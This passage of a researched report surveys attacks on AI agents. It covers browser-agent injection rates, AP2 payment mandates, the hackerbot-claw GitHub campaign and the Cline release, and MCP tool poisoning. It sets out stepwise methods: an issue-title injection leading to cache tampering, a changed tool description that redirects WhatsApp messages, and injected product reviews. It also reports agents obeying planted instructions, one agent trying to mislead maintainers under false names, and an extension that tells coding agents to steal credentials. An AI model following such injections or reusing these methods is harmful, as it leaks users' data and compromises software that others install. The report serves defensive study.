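| 2026, stronger attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (November 2025 safeguards) |
| 2026, stronger attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026, stronger attacks | Claude Fable 5 | Not given | 0.3% |

Only the three 2026 rows are comparable with one another. The table does not show a steady fall from 23.6% to zero, because Anthropic changed the attacks, the models and the grading along the way. Claude Opus 4.5 with the November safeguards scored 1.4% on one test and 16.7% on the next. New attacks are the more likely cause of that difference, though some of it may come from the grading and from how long the model could think. The November safeguards had worked well mainly against attacks that Anthropic already knew, and the same could be true of the current safeguards.

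A result of zero also has a margin of error. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, using figures from the model's system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model. If those scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with no successes, since (1 − 0.023)<sup>129</sup> is about 5%. Attackers do not choose their methods at random, so the real uncertainty is greater.

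OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections from OpenAI's automated attacker, up from 96.23%. This is an average over individual attempts. OpenAI trains its models against an attacker of the same kind, so the figure may be less informative about unfamiliar attacks. In another test, the agent had a browsing task and could reach a simulated message board filled with improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

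The two companies' internal rates can't be compared, because each company wrote its own attacks and counted successes in its own way. Both have also used a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds. OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on, and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. These figures are the closest thing to a comparison between the two developers, and Anthropic's are lower. However, OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of a public contest, and Anthropic's may have used a different selection. The benchmark covers coding and other tool use as well as computer use, so it doesn't test browser agents alone. A public competition involving 13 models provides a more independent check.

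### Confirmations

Developers also rely on users to catch attacks that the model misses. In the 2025 pilot, Claude asked for confirmation before publishing content, making purchases or sharing personal data, and OpenAI's agents ask before actions such as sending an email. A confirmation request can stop an attack that has already fooled the model, but only if the user reads it, and people often do not.

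The agent must also check with the user at the right times. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to ask, and the Astra system card reports its effect in simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The policy reduced the share of tests with an unintended outcome from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. It did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tests mostly cover an agent's own mistakes, and an injected instruction could also tell the agent not to ask.

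Anthropic has since changed Claude in Chrome to approve actions automatically if the classifier labels them safe, instead of asking the user about each step. Users can switch this off. The change means fewer requests for approval, but the classifier now makes many decisions that a person used to make.

### The July 2026 flaw in Claude for Chrome

In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security published a way to misuse Claude for Chrome that required no injected text. The Hacker News (2026) examined the extension's code and confirmed the finding. A click on Anthropic's website, claude.ai, could start one of nine built-in tasks, and Claude for Chrome did not check that a person had clicked. Any other extension with permission to run code on that site could fake the click. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Another could change sales records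 in Salesforce, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* (2026).

An attacker would first need a malicious extension in the victim's browser, and could not choose the wording of the task. In the default mode at the time, the user also had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on.

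Manifold also found that a setting in the address of Claude's side panel could switch off all permission checks. Only the extension itself could create such an address, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to exploit it.

Manifold reported both problems on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said the first was part of ClaudeBleed, a problem it was already tracking, which "remains open pending a complete fix". The security company LayerX had found ClaudeBleed in April, when other extensions could send Claude any instruction. Anthropic responded in May by limiting those extensions to the nine tasks. It classed Manifold's second report as informational because the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended.

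Anthropic marked its internal report on the first problem as resolved before June 9. The faulty code was unchanged in the July 7 version, eight releases after the one Manifold had tested, and there was no patch as of July 14. According to Manifold, rejecting fake clicks would take one line of code.

The flaw could be exploited whichever Claude model the user had selected. Training the model to recognise injections could not have prevented this, because the task came from Anthropic's own list and the model received it as a genuine user request.

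## Agents that can spend money

A browser agent logged in to a shop can buy things with the card stored there. The shop and the bank see an ordinary order from a known customer, even if the agent placed it because of an injected instruction. Existing payment systems are designed on the assumption that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, according to the documentation for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google announced AP2 in September 2025 as a way to prove what a customer has authorised an agent to buy. PYMNTS reported in *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal.

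### How a purchase works under the protocol

AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has agreed to. To sign a record, a program uses a secret key to compute a code from the record's exact contents. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the record and that nobody has since changed any of it, even one digit of the price.

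The 2025 version had three mandates. Suppose a shopper asks an agent to find white running shoes, an example that Digital Commerce 360 used when it covered the launch:

1. The agent writes the request, including preferences such as size and brand, into an Intent Mandate, which the shopper approves.
2. The agent asks a merchant for suitable shoes and ranks the ones on offer, and the shopper settles on a pair.
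3. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the delivery and payment details, and the merchant works out the final price with tax and shipping. All of this goes into a Cart Mandate, which the shopper reviews and signs.
4. The shopper signs a Payment Mandate, which authorises the charge. The merchant's payment processor checks the signature and takes the payment.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a later version of the specification, has two kinds of mandate: a Checkout Mandate for the basket and a Payment Mandate for the charge. The merchant signs the basket first. Both mandates then refer to it by its hash, a short code that changes if anything in the basket changes, so an approval for one basket cannot be used to pay for another.

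The shopper can also approve a purchase in advance by signing an "open" mandate, which contains only limits, such as a maximum price. The agent later finds a product, fills in the details and signs the completed mandate with its own key. The merchant checks the basket against the shopper's limits, and the credential provider checks the payment. AP2 requires ordinary code to carry out these checks, even where a language model handles the merchant's other communication. It also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows and forbids the agent from using one for several different orders.

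### What a signature proves

AP2's specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. The shopper signs on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code with no language model. A hijacked agent therefore cannot show the shopper one basket and obtain a signature for another. The agent receives permission for one purchase, or a narrow range of purchases, instead of free use of the card, which resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy.

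However, the specification does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. The agent fills in the mandates after reading product descriptions and reviews by strangers. If any of that text contains an injection, the agent may put the wrong shoes in the basket, and every signature will still be valid. A shopper who checks the basket can reject shoes of the wrong colour, but cannot see a better pair that the agent left out. If the shopper signed only limits in advance, any pair within those limits will pass.

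### Tests with manipulated shops

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested whether an injection could influence the agent's choice in this way. They built a shopping system that followed the 2025 protocol, using invented customer data and four agents running on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. The user always asked for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials without an attack, the agent recommended suitable products. When the researchers hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and all the resulting mandates were valid.

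In six of the ten trials, the top product clearly contradicted the user's request, for example by being the wrong brand. In the other four, it partly matched the request, so the injection's effect is harder to judge. The researchers measured rankings, not completed purchases. A shopper would still have had to approve the basket, and might well have noticed the six mismatches.

In a second attack, a malicious user typed instructions asking for other customers' stored data. The system exposed such data in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt in three more. With so few trials, the true rate of exposure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. In one failure, the system accepted the user's claim to be someone else without checking it. Version 0.2 of AP2 requires the credential provider to verify access in ordinary code, so a system that follows it should not fail this way.

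Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, ran a larger test in a working imitation of an online shop. They attacked two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, in 3,168 runs, testing each agent with both GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. For indirect injections, the attacker could write only where ordinary reviewers and sellers can, such as in reviews, ratings and product details. These attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model.

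The attackers' goals included unwanted purchases, altered orders, leaked personal information and damage to competing sellers. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of the runs and mostly left the user's own task intact, so a shopper who checked only whether the right item had arrived would usually miss the attack. Attacks aimed at sellers succeeded most often. For example, an injected review might steer the agent towards one product, and other sellers would lose the sale even if the user found the purchase acceptable.

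A dishonest shop can also change the basket or the price directly. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a violation rate of 27% when the shop added items to the basket and 90% when it changed the price, even with a prompt meant to reduce such failures. GPT-5.1 consistently missed the price changes. Signed mandates would help more against these changes than against a biased ranking, because the shopper either sees the final basket and price before signing or has already set a limit that the payment must stay within.

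These results all come from agents running on models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models resist injections much better, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser tests show, so the rates are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed against an agent on sale in late 2026. Fake reviews may be harder to train against, though, because a review can mislead an agent without containing any instruction.

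### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied both kinds of manipulation in a simulation built at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger of the two markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were restaurants in one set of experiments and contractors in another, and all the data was invented. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and several small open-weight models.

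The researchers scored each purchase by its benefit to the customer:

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

Here *V* is the value to the customer of having the whole request met, *P* is the price paid, and *F* is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer required and 0 otherwise. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the requested items. If a meal costs $20 on average, *V* is $40, so a customer who pays $20 for the right meal gains $20, and one who pays $20 for the wrong meal loses $20.

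To test manipulation, the researchers gave businesses five kinds of dishonest description:

- invented awards and certificates;
- fabricated reviews and claims of popularity;
- warnings that competitors were unsafe;
- an injection telling customers' agents to choose the business; and
- a stronger injection containing false emergency alerts about named competitors.

The first three are familiar forms of dishonest advertising, and a filter for injected commands might miss them. Bansal and colleagues report vulnerabilities across the models they tested.

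Sellers could also gain an advantage without lying, by responding first. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that agents with more options start more conversations with unsuitable businesses, then accept poor offers that arrive early.

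These models are also out of date, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash already came close to the best possible result when the search returned only the three best matches. But AP2's signatures would not have revealed any of these problems. An agent that took the first of 100 offers could still produce a valid mandate.

### Spending limits and confirmations in Dots and Muse

The main safeguard in late 2026 is that a person approves each purchase. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which launched on November 13, 2026, initially for Pro subscribers in the US. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that once a card is in the wallet, the agent must show the user every order before paying, including what it plans to buy, the full price and which card it will charge. The user then approves the order with a face or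 fingerprint scan, or something similar. OpenAI keeps a record of what the user allowed, which serves a similar purpose to AP2's signed basket.

The card network issues a substitute card number, with its own security code and expiry date, only after the approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number, so a prompt injection cannot make the agent leak it.

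Wallet's planned spending limits are not yet available. In June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that users would be able to set spending caps and restrict which merchants an agent could use. At the November launch, OpenAI still described limits on spending, categories and time periods as plans for a later stage, when it expects users to let their agents handle purchases entirely. Such limits would cap the losses from a hijacked agent, but at that stage a person would no longer review each purchase.

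Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026. More than 10 million people had used it by late October, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Muse can propose an action, but a separate program called Sentinel decides whether to allow it, block it or ask the user. Users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

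Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. The user approves the total in the chat. If the shop does not accept Link, the wallet issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase, so a hijacked agent could not spend the money elsewhere. When Muse reached the UK in November, Meta said that users would have to approve every purchase separately, even if they had already connected the shop and saved a card.

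GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) points out that users can still approve the wrong item. For example, the price of a pair of shoes may look right even if the size is wrong. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed if the user has already authorised them.

Even careful users see only what the agent shows them. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, which gives Meta a financial interest in what users buy. OpenAI currently takes no cut of Wallet purchases.

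### Losses and who bears them

The tests described above took place in simulated shops and document no confirmed loss to a real customer from a hijacked purchasing agent. An agent can also waste money without an attacker, so a story such as The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* is not in itself evidence of a hijacking. Real cases may be hard to spot, because a shopper whose agent bought acceptable but overpriced shoes may never suspect that a product description influenced the choice.

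If a purchase goes wrong, existing card rules are the starting point. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that users keep their card's protections for "eligible disputes", and Constantin gives a defective item as an example. Under the arrangement Axios reported in June, Visa handles fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks (reversals of card payments after a dispute).

It is less clear what happens when an injection determined which product the agent picked and the user approved the purchase. The shoes are not defective, and the user's fingerprint scan is evidence that the purchase was authorised. The seller may be innocent too, if the injection was in a stranger's review. Businesses that accept Wallet control their own returns, so the buyer's most practical remedy may be to send the shoes back. Some businesses don't allow agents to buy from them. Amazon blocks them from buying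 on its site, and United Airlines said in November that it would stop them from booking tickets.

AP2 provides evidence for disputes but no rules for deciding them. Its mandates and receipts can show whether the merchant charged for a different basket or the agent exceeded the shopper's limits, and in those cases fault should be fairly clear. But if the agent followed a stranger's instruction while staying within its limits, the same records would show a valid purchase.

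## Coding agents in GitHub projects: the hackerbot-claw campaign and the Cline release

A hijacked agent in a software project can harm everyone who installs the software, while a hijacked shopping agent mainly harms its own user. Many projects keep their code on GitHub, where anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change that a maintainer accepts or rejects). Some projects now use AI agents to read and answer both.

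### Automated jobs and their secrets

GitHub Actions is a service that runs a project's automated jobs. A job starts when something happens in the project, such as a new issue, comment or pull request, and runs on a temporary machine. The job may test a change, tidy its formatting or publish a new version of the software. Some jobs hold secrets, such as access tokens (credentials, not the tokens a language model reads). Anyone with a write-access token can change the project's code.

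Outsiders usually propose changes by opening a pull request from a fork, their own copy of the project. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that, by default, GitHub does not expose secrets to jobs started by these pull requests. Maintainers can choose a different trigger that runs the job with the project's own permissions, which is reasonable for chores such as labelling pull requests. But if the job also downloads and runs the outsider's code, that code has access to the project's secrets before any maintainer has accepted the change. Datadog Security Labs advises maintainers to avoid this trigger where possible, and never to run code from the pull request in such a job.

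Maintainers can also make the mistake of pasting text that an outsider controls, such as a file name, straight into a command. This mistake, called script injection, closely resembles SQL injection and has a similar remedy.

Neither mistake involves a language model. A job that includes an AI agent is also open to prompt injection through an issue or pull request. If the agent can run commands, the outsider may be able to use it to run them.

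### The hackerbot-claw campaign

The GitHub account hackerbot-claw appeared on February 20, 2026. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Over the next ten days, it attacked the automated jobs of at least seven projects (Sharma, 2026, *hackerbot-claw*). On March 1, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, warned that the campaign was still under way.

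| Project | How the attack got in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Altered script that a job ran | Code ran; token with write access stolen |
| Akri | Altered script that a job ran | Code ran |
| Trivy | Altered setup file that a job ran | Code ran; attacker took over the project |
| Microsoft's AI discovery agent | Command hidden in a branch name | Code probably ran |
| Datadog's configuration scanner | Command hidden in a file name | Code probably ran |
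| RustPython | Command hidden in a branch name | Command started but failed |
| Ambient Code platform | Instructions planted for an AI reviewer | Claude Code refused |

Sharma puts the number of compromised projects at four, five and six in different parts of the same post. His evidence confirms that the attacker's code ran in three. In the Microsoft and Datadog cases, he infers this from unexplained pauses of about two and a half minutes. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) also counts three confirmed cases.

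It is less certain that an AI agent ran the campaign by itself. Sharma treats the account as fully autonomous, but Cohen calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous". According to Pillar Security (2026), the account's profile page updated itself with the results of each session, which is consistent with automation. The account also tried six times over 18 hours to break into awesome-go, revising its approach after each failure. A person directing an agent, or using ordinary scripts, could have done the same, and the claim about Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the attacker.

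Only the attack on Ambient Code used prompt injection. The other six exploited ordinary mistakes in how the projects had set up their jobs, and would have worked equally well for a human attacker. Datadog's maintainers responded within nine hours by letting only members start the job, keeping file names separate from commands, and reducing the permissions of several jobs.

### The takeover of Trivy

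Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known security flaws, and many companies run it automatically in their own jobs. One of Trivy's jobs had combined the risky trigger with outsiders' code since October 2025, and a scanner from the security company BoostSecurity flagged the problem that November.

Sharma writes that on February 28 hackerbot-claw opened a pull request on Trivy, stole an access token and used it to take over the project. Later evidence suggests that the attacker already had the token. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026) reports that another account, MegaGame10418, had opened a pull request on Trivy just after midnight UTC on February 27 and closed it about a minute later. The pull request's code was written to search the job's memory for secrets and send them out. *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* (Robert,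 2026) relays a timeline, compiled from audit logs by Trivy's lead maintainer, in which someone was using the stolen token by noon on February 27, about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw's pull request.

The maintainer thinks the same attacker was probably behind both accounts, but the public evidence doesn't show that an AI agent stole the token.

On February 28, hackerbot-claw left a message in the Trivy project claiming to have revoked the token to protect it. Less than a day later, the attacker used the stolen token to delete years of releases and replace the project with an empty one. The claim was false unless it referred to a different token.

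Aqua restored the project and replaced some but not all of its credentials. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attacker used credentials that were still valid to publish a malicious version of Trivy on March 19. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy inside other projects' jobs, to malicious code. The code stole passwords and keys, then let the normal scan run, so users had no obvious sign of trouble.

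This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. More than 10,000 GitHub jobs referred to the add-on, according to BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026). The malicious code stayed available through it for about twelve hours. BoostSecurity considers it "highly likely" that the attacker used the same token as in February. Aqua found no sign that the attack had affected its commercial products. Neither account mentions prompt injection in the March attack.

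### The extension that gave orders to coding agents

The attacker also used the access gained in February to publish two malicious versions of Trivy's extension for the code editor VS Code. They appeared on Open VSX, an extension marketplace, on February 27 and 28. According to Robert's summary of an analysis by the security company Socket, the extension tried to start five coding agents on the developer's computer, including Claude, Codex and Gemini, in their most permissive modes. The first version gave the agents a prompt of about 2,000 words telling them to collect credentials and other sensitive data and send them out by any available channel. The second told them to put their findings in a report and upload it to GitHub.

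OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws and malicious packages, confirms that both versions tried to run AI tools in this way. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28353* (2026), published three weeks earlier, lists only the first version.

The extension was already running on the developer's computer and started the agents as the developer would, so the instructions would have reached the model as a genuine user request, as with the July 2026 flaw in Claude for Chrome. Robert calls this prompt injection, but the agents did not treat a stranger's data as an instruction. An agent might still have refused because the request was plainly harmful, and a sandbox could have kept the agent away from the credentials.

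The malicious versions were available for about 34 hours. Robert found no published count of installations and no public repository with the name that the second version's reports were supposed to use, so it is unclear whether the agents stole anything.

### Claude Code's refusal

The Ambient Code platform used Claude Code to review pull requests automatically. Claude Code reads a project's standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and the review job loaded this file from the pull request author's copy of the project. The attacker replaced it with instructions to alter the project's front page, save the change to the project and post a comment approving the pull request.

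Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to follow the planted text and posted a public warning about it. The attacker tried again with a version disguised as review guidelines. Claude refused again, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents. The job logged the model's reasoning, and the passages Sharma quotes show that the model identified the file as an attack.

Sharma's account describes two defences that held, although he concludes that Claude's detection was the only one in the whole campaign. The other was the job's permissions, which let Claude read pull requests and comment on them but not change files. Claude therefore could not have altered the front page even if it had obeyed. It could have posted the false approval, which might have misled a maintainer. An agent in a UK test similarly tried to mislead maintainers by approaching them under false names.

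The project's settings also let any GitHub user start the review, which Anthropic's documentation describes as a significant security risk. The job printed a warning about this each time the attacker triggered it.

### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that had recently reached five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its developers added an agent to read and sort incoming GitHub issues. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, could run any command on the machine hosting it, and started whenever anyone opened an issue.

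The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger within days. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how an attacker could have used the agent to publish software in Cline's name:

1. The attacker opens an issue with a title that tells the agent to install a helper program.
2. The agent installs it, which runs the attacker's code before the model has any chance to inspect it.
3. The code tampers with the project's cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to make later jobs faster. The job that handles issues has no power to publish software, but it shares the cache with one that does.
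4. The job that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads the altered files, and the attacker's code steals the publishing tokens.

Tokens for the nightly version also worked for the normal one. Khan reproduced only the first part of the attack, on a copy of the project, and Claude installed the program in every attempt. Claude may have obeyed because the request looked like a routine setup step. But a newer Claude model refused when it was openly asked to vandalise a project.

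Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach the company. After getting no response, he published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry from which developers install packages. The next day, Khan received an anonymous message claiming that stolen Cline credentials still worked. He forwarded it to Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

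On February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the only functional change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. The release was available for about eight hours and did not affect Cline's editor extensions. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a researcher at Endor Labs judged the overall impact low, partly because the script did not start OpenClaw's background service.

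### How strong the link is

Cline confirms that the issue agent was vulnerable, that the flaw exposed its publishing credentials, and that someone published the release with a token Cline had failed to revoke. The company presents the agent as the attacker's entry point, but its post-mortem includes no record of the agent following instructions in a malicious issue or of anyone taking the token.

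The best evidence for that step comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue that an unknown account had opened on Cline's project on January 28, twelve days before Khan published. The issue's title contained an instruction for the agent to install a program, worded much like Khan's own tests. Khan had run those tests in a public repository, so the attacker could have copied them.

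Khan also found that Cline's nightly release jobs had failed in unusual ways between January 31 and February 3. The failures matched the traces left by a tool he had published to demonstrate cache tampering. He wrote that it was unclear whether the attacker had started with the issue agent, but called this "the most obvious path".

Bargury could not recover the attacker's code, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Bargury has high confidence that whoever opened the January issue also published the release, but this is an inference from the sequence of events. The issue agent is still by far the most likely entry point, given the copied wording and the traces in the release jobs a few days later.

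Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because the release did so little. The day before, the same account had used script injection through a branch name to attack a test project belonging to the software company New Relic. The attacker seems to have treated prompt injection as another way to break into an automated job.

Cline has since removed the agent and stopped using cached files in jobs that hold publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific job and version of the code. Cline concluded that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access" (the ability to run commands on the machine).

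### Guan's attacks on agents from three companies

Cline's settings were unusually permissive, but agents supplied by large companies had a similar weakness. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports on work by the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. They got three agents to reveal credentials by placing instructions in ordinary GitHub text:

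| Agent | Where the instructions were | Bounty | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | $100 | Rated it critical and blocked one tool |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | $1,337 | Added warnings to the system prompt |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | $500 | Called it a known architectural limitation |

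The first two attacks needed no action from the victim, but for the third, someone in the project had to assign the issue to Copilot. The researchers' attacks sent the stolen credentials out through GitHub itself, for example in a comment. Sharma's company sells a tool that blocks connections to unapproved addresses, and he argues that it would have stopped hackerbot-claw, which relied on an outside server. Such a tool would do much less against Guan's method, because a job on GitHub normally has to connect to GitHub.

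Guan considers the repairs too narrow. Google added warnings but left its agent with the same tools, so an injection that got past the warnings could do as much damage as before. Anthropic blocked the tool used in the demonstration instead of allowing only the tools a security review needs. Guan thinks a modified attack would still work in principle, although he did not attempt a complete one after the repair.

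Microsoft separately found another way to reach secrets in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action. The software removed secrets from the environment of commands that the agent ran, but it did not similarly protect the agent's file-reading tool, which could read an Anthropic key. Blocking individual tools leaves gaps like this. Guan recommends more broadly that powerful tools and secrets be kept away from any agent that reads strangers' text.

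None of the three companies published a security advisory or requested an entry in the public catalogue of flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* (Microsoft owns GitHub). The Next Web objects that people using older versions would not know they were at risk. GitHub's decision fits its view that the problem is a design limitation, but customers need to know about such limitations too. Anthropic's decision is harder to defend, because it rated the flaw critical and changed its product. Microsoft published an advisory for EchoLeak even though customers did not need to install anything.

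### What a scan of the repository can miss

Scanning a project's files can reveal a badly configured job, as BoostSecurity's scanner did at Trivy. But a repository can be clean when someone scans it and still lead an agent or an automated job to malicious code later. In the attack on Cline, the instruction was in the title of an issue, and the program it told the agent to install came from elsewhere. In the March attack on Trivy, other projects' files did not change, and their jobs requested the same version of trivy-action as before, but that version label now pointed to different code.

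Aqua therefore advises projects to identify each add-on by the hash of its exact contents, because an attacker cannot make that hash point to different code. Someone still has to check the code itself. BoostSecurity found that the attacker had used a hash in Trivy's own release job. This looked like good security practice, but the hash pointed to a malicious change attributed to a well-known developer.

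## Add-ons, connectors and stored memory: MCP and OpenClaw

The March attack on Trivy reached other companies through an external add-on that their automated jobs loaded. Personal AI agents also depend on parts that other people write. Users connect these agents to email and messaging services and install skills, which are packages of instructions, and often code, for a particular task. Many agents also keep notes and reread them in later sessions. An attacker who can change any of these parts may influence everything the agent does afterwards.

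### What each layer trusts

In computer security, one part of a system trusts another if it acts on what the other supplies without checking it. The table shows what each layer of a typical agent trusts.

| Layer | What it does | What it typically trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces answers and tool calls | Any text in the prompt, though training makes it favour some sources |
| Running program | Assembles the prompt and executes tool calls | The model's tool calls, within the permissions the user has set |
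| Connectors | Link the agent to outside services | The descriptions and results that each service's software supplies |
| Skills | Teach the agent a task | The publisher of the skill |
| Memory files | Carry notes and preferences into later sessions | Whatever the agent wrote earlier |
| Credentials | Open the user's accounts | Whoever holds them |
| Host machine | Runs the software and stores the files | Programs that the user has started |

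*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and divides the stack into a different set of seven layers, including governance and coordination between agents. Chu argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, an email filter will not catch a malicious skill, because the skill does not arrive by email.

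A control can still limit the damage from an attack it fails to detect. For example, the Frontier Model Forum brief notes that an injection may do little harm if the agent runs in a tight sandbox with few permissions.

### Tool poisoning

To connect an agent to a service through MCP, a developer writes an MCP server, a program that offers the agent a set of tools. Each tool comes with a description of what it does and when to use it. The agent's software puts the descriptions from all the connected servers into the prompt so that the model can choose between the tools. Whoever runs a server can therefore give the model instructions by putting them in a tool's description.

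The security company Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning". Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on April 1, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor among the providers whose products were susceptible. Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated an attack on an agent in Cursor that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages:

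1. The user also connects the agent to a server that the attacker controls. It offers a tool that supplies a fact of the day, and the user approves it after seeing a harmless description.
2. The next time the attacker's server starts, it supplies a different description. This one tells the agent to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker and include the user's earlier messages. Cursor does not tell the user that the description has changed.
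3. When the user asks the agent to send a message, the agent calls the genuine WhatsApp tool but follows the attacker's instructions about how to use it.
4. Cursor asks the user to confirm. The box shows an unfamiliar phone number and what looks like a short greeting, while the stolen messages are out of view unless the user scrolls to the right.

The attacker's server only had to supply a tool description. The agent never had to call the tool, so sandboxing the server would not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because the agent had the same access to the messages as the user.

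Invariant Labs later got a similar result without a malicious server by sending the user a WhatsApp message containing a prompt injection. The agent leaked details of the user's contacts when it read the message. This version was somewhat harder to get working, perhaps because models give tool results less weight than tool descriptions. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, gave no success rates, so the demonstrations show that both attacks were possible in April 2025 but not how reliable they were.

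Some developers direct users to a directory of vetted tools, according to the Frontier Model Forum brief. Users can test other tools in a sandbox before giving them real data. Neither check would catch a later change to a tool's description. To detect one, the agent's software could store a hash of the description the user approved and ask for approval again if the description changes. Aqua similarly advises projects to identify add-ons by their exact contents.

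### Ordinary flaws in MCP software

Attackers can also exploit MCP software without prompt injection. One example is CVE-2025-49596, a flaw in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers. The part of the tool that starts servers did not check who was sending it requests, so a malicious website could run commands on a developer's computer. Another flaw, CVE-2025-6514, affected mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to servers elsewhere on the internet. A malicious server could make the program run commands during login. Both flaws have severity ratings above 9 out of 10, and the developers have fixed them.

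Many MCP servers also lack a login. Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026) reports a May count by Censys, a company that scans the internet. Anyone could connect to these servers, which were at 8,758 internet addresses, without credentials. Some may offer only public information, so the count does not show how many put private data or accounts at risk.

### OpenClaw installations on the open internet

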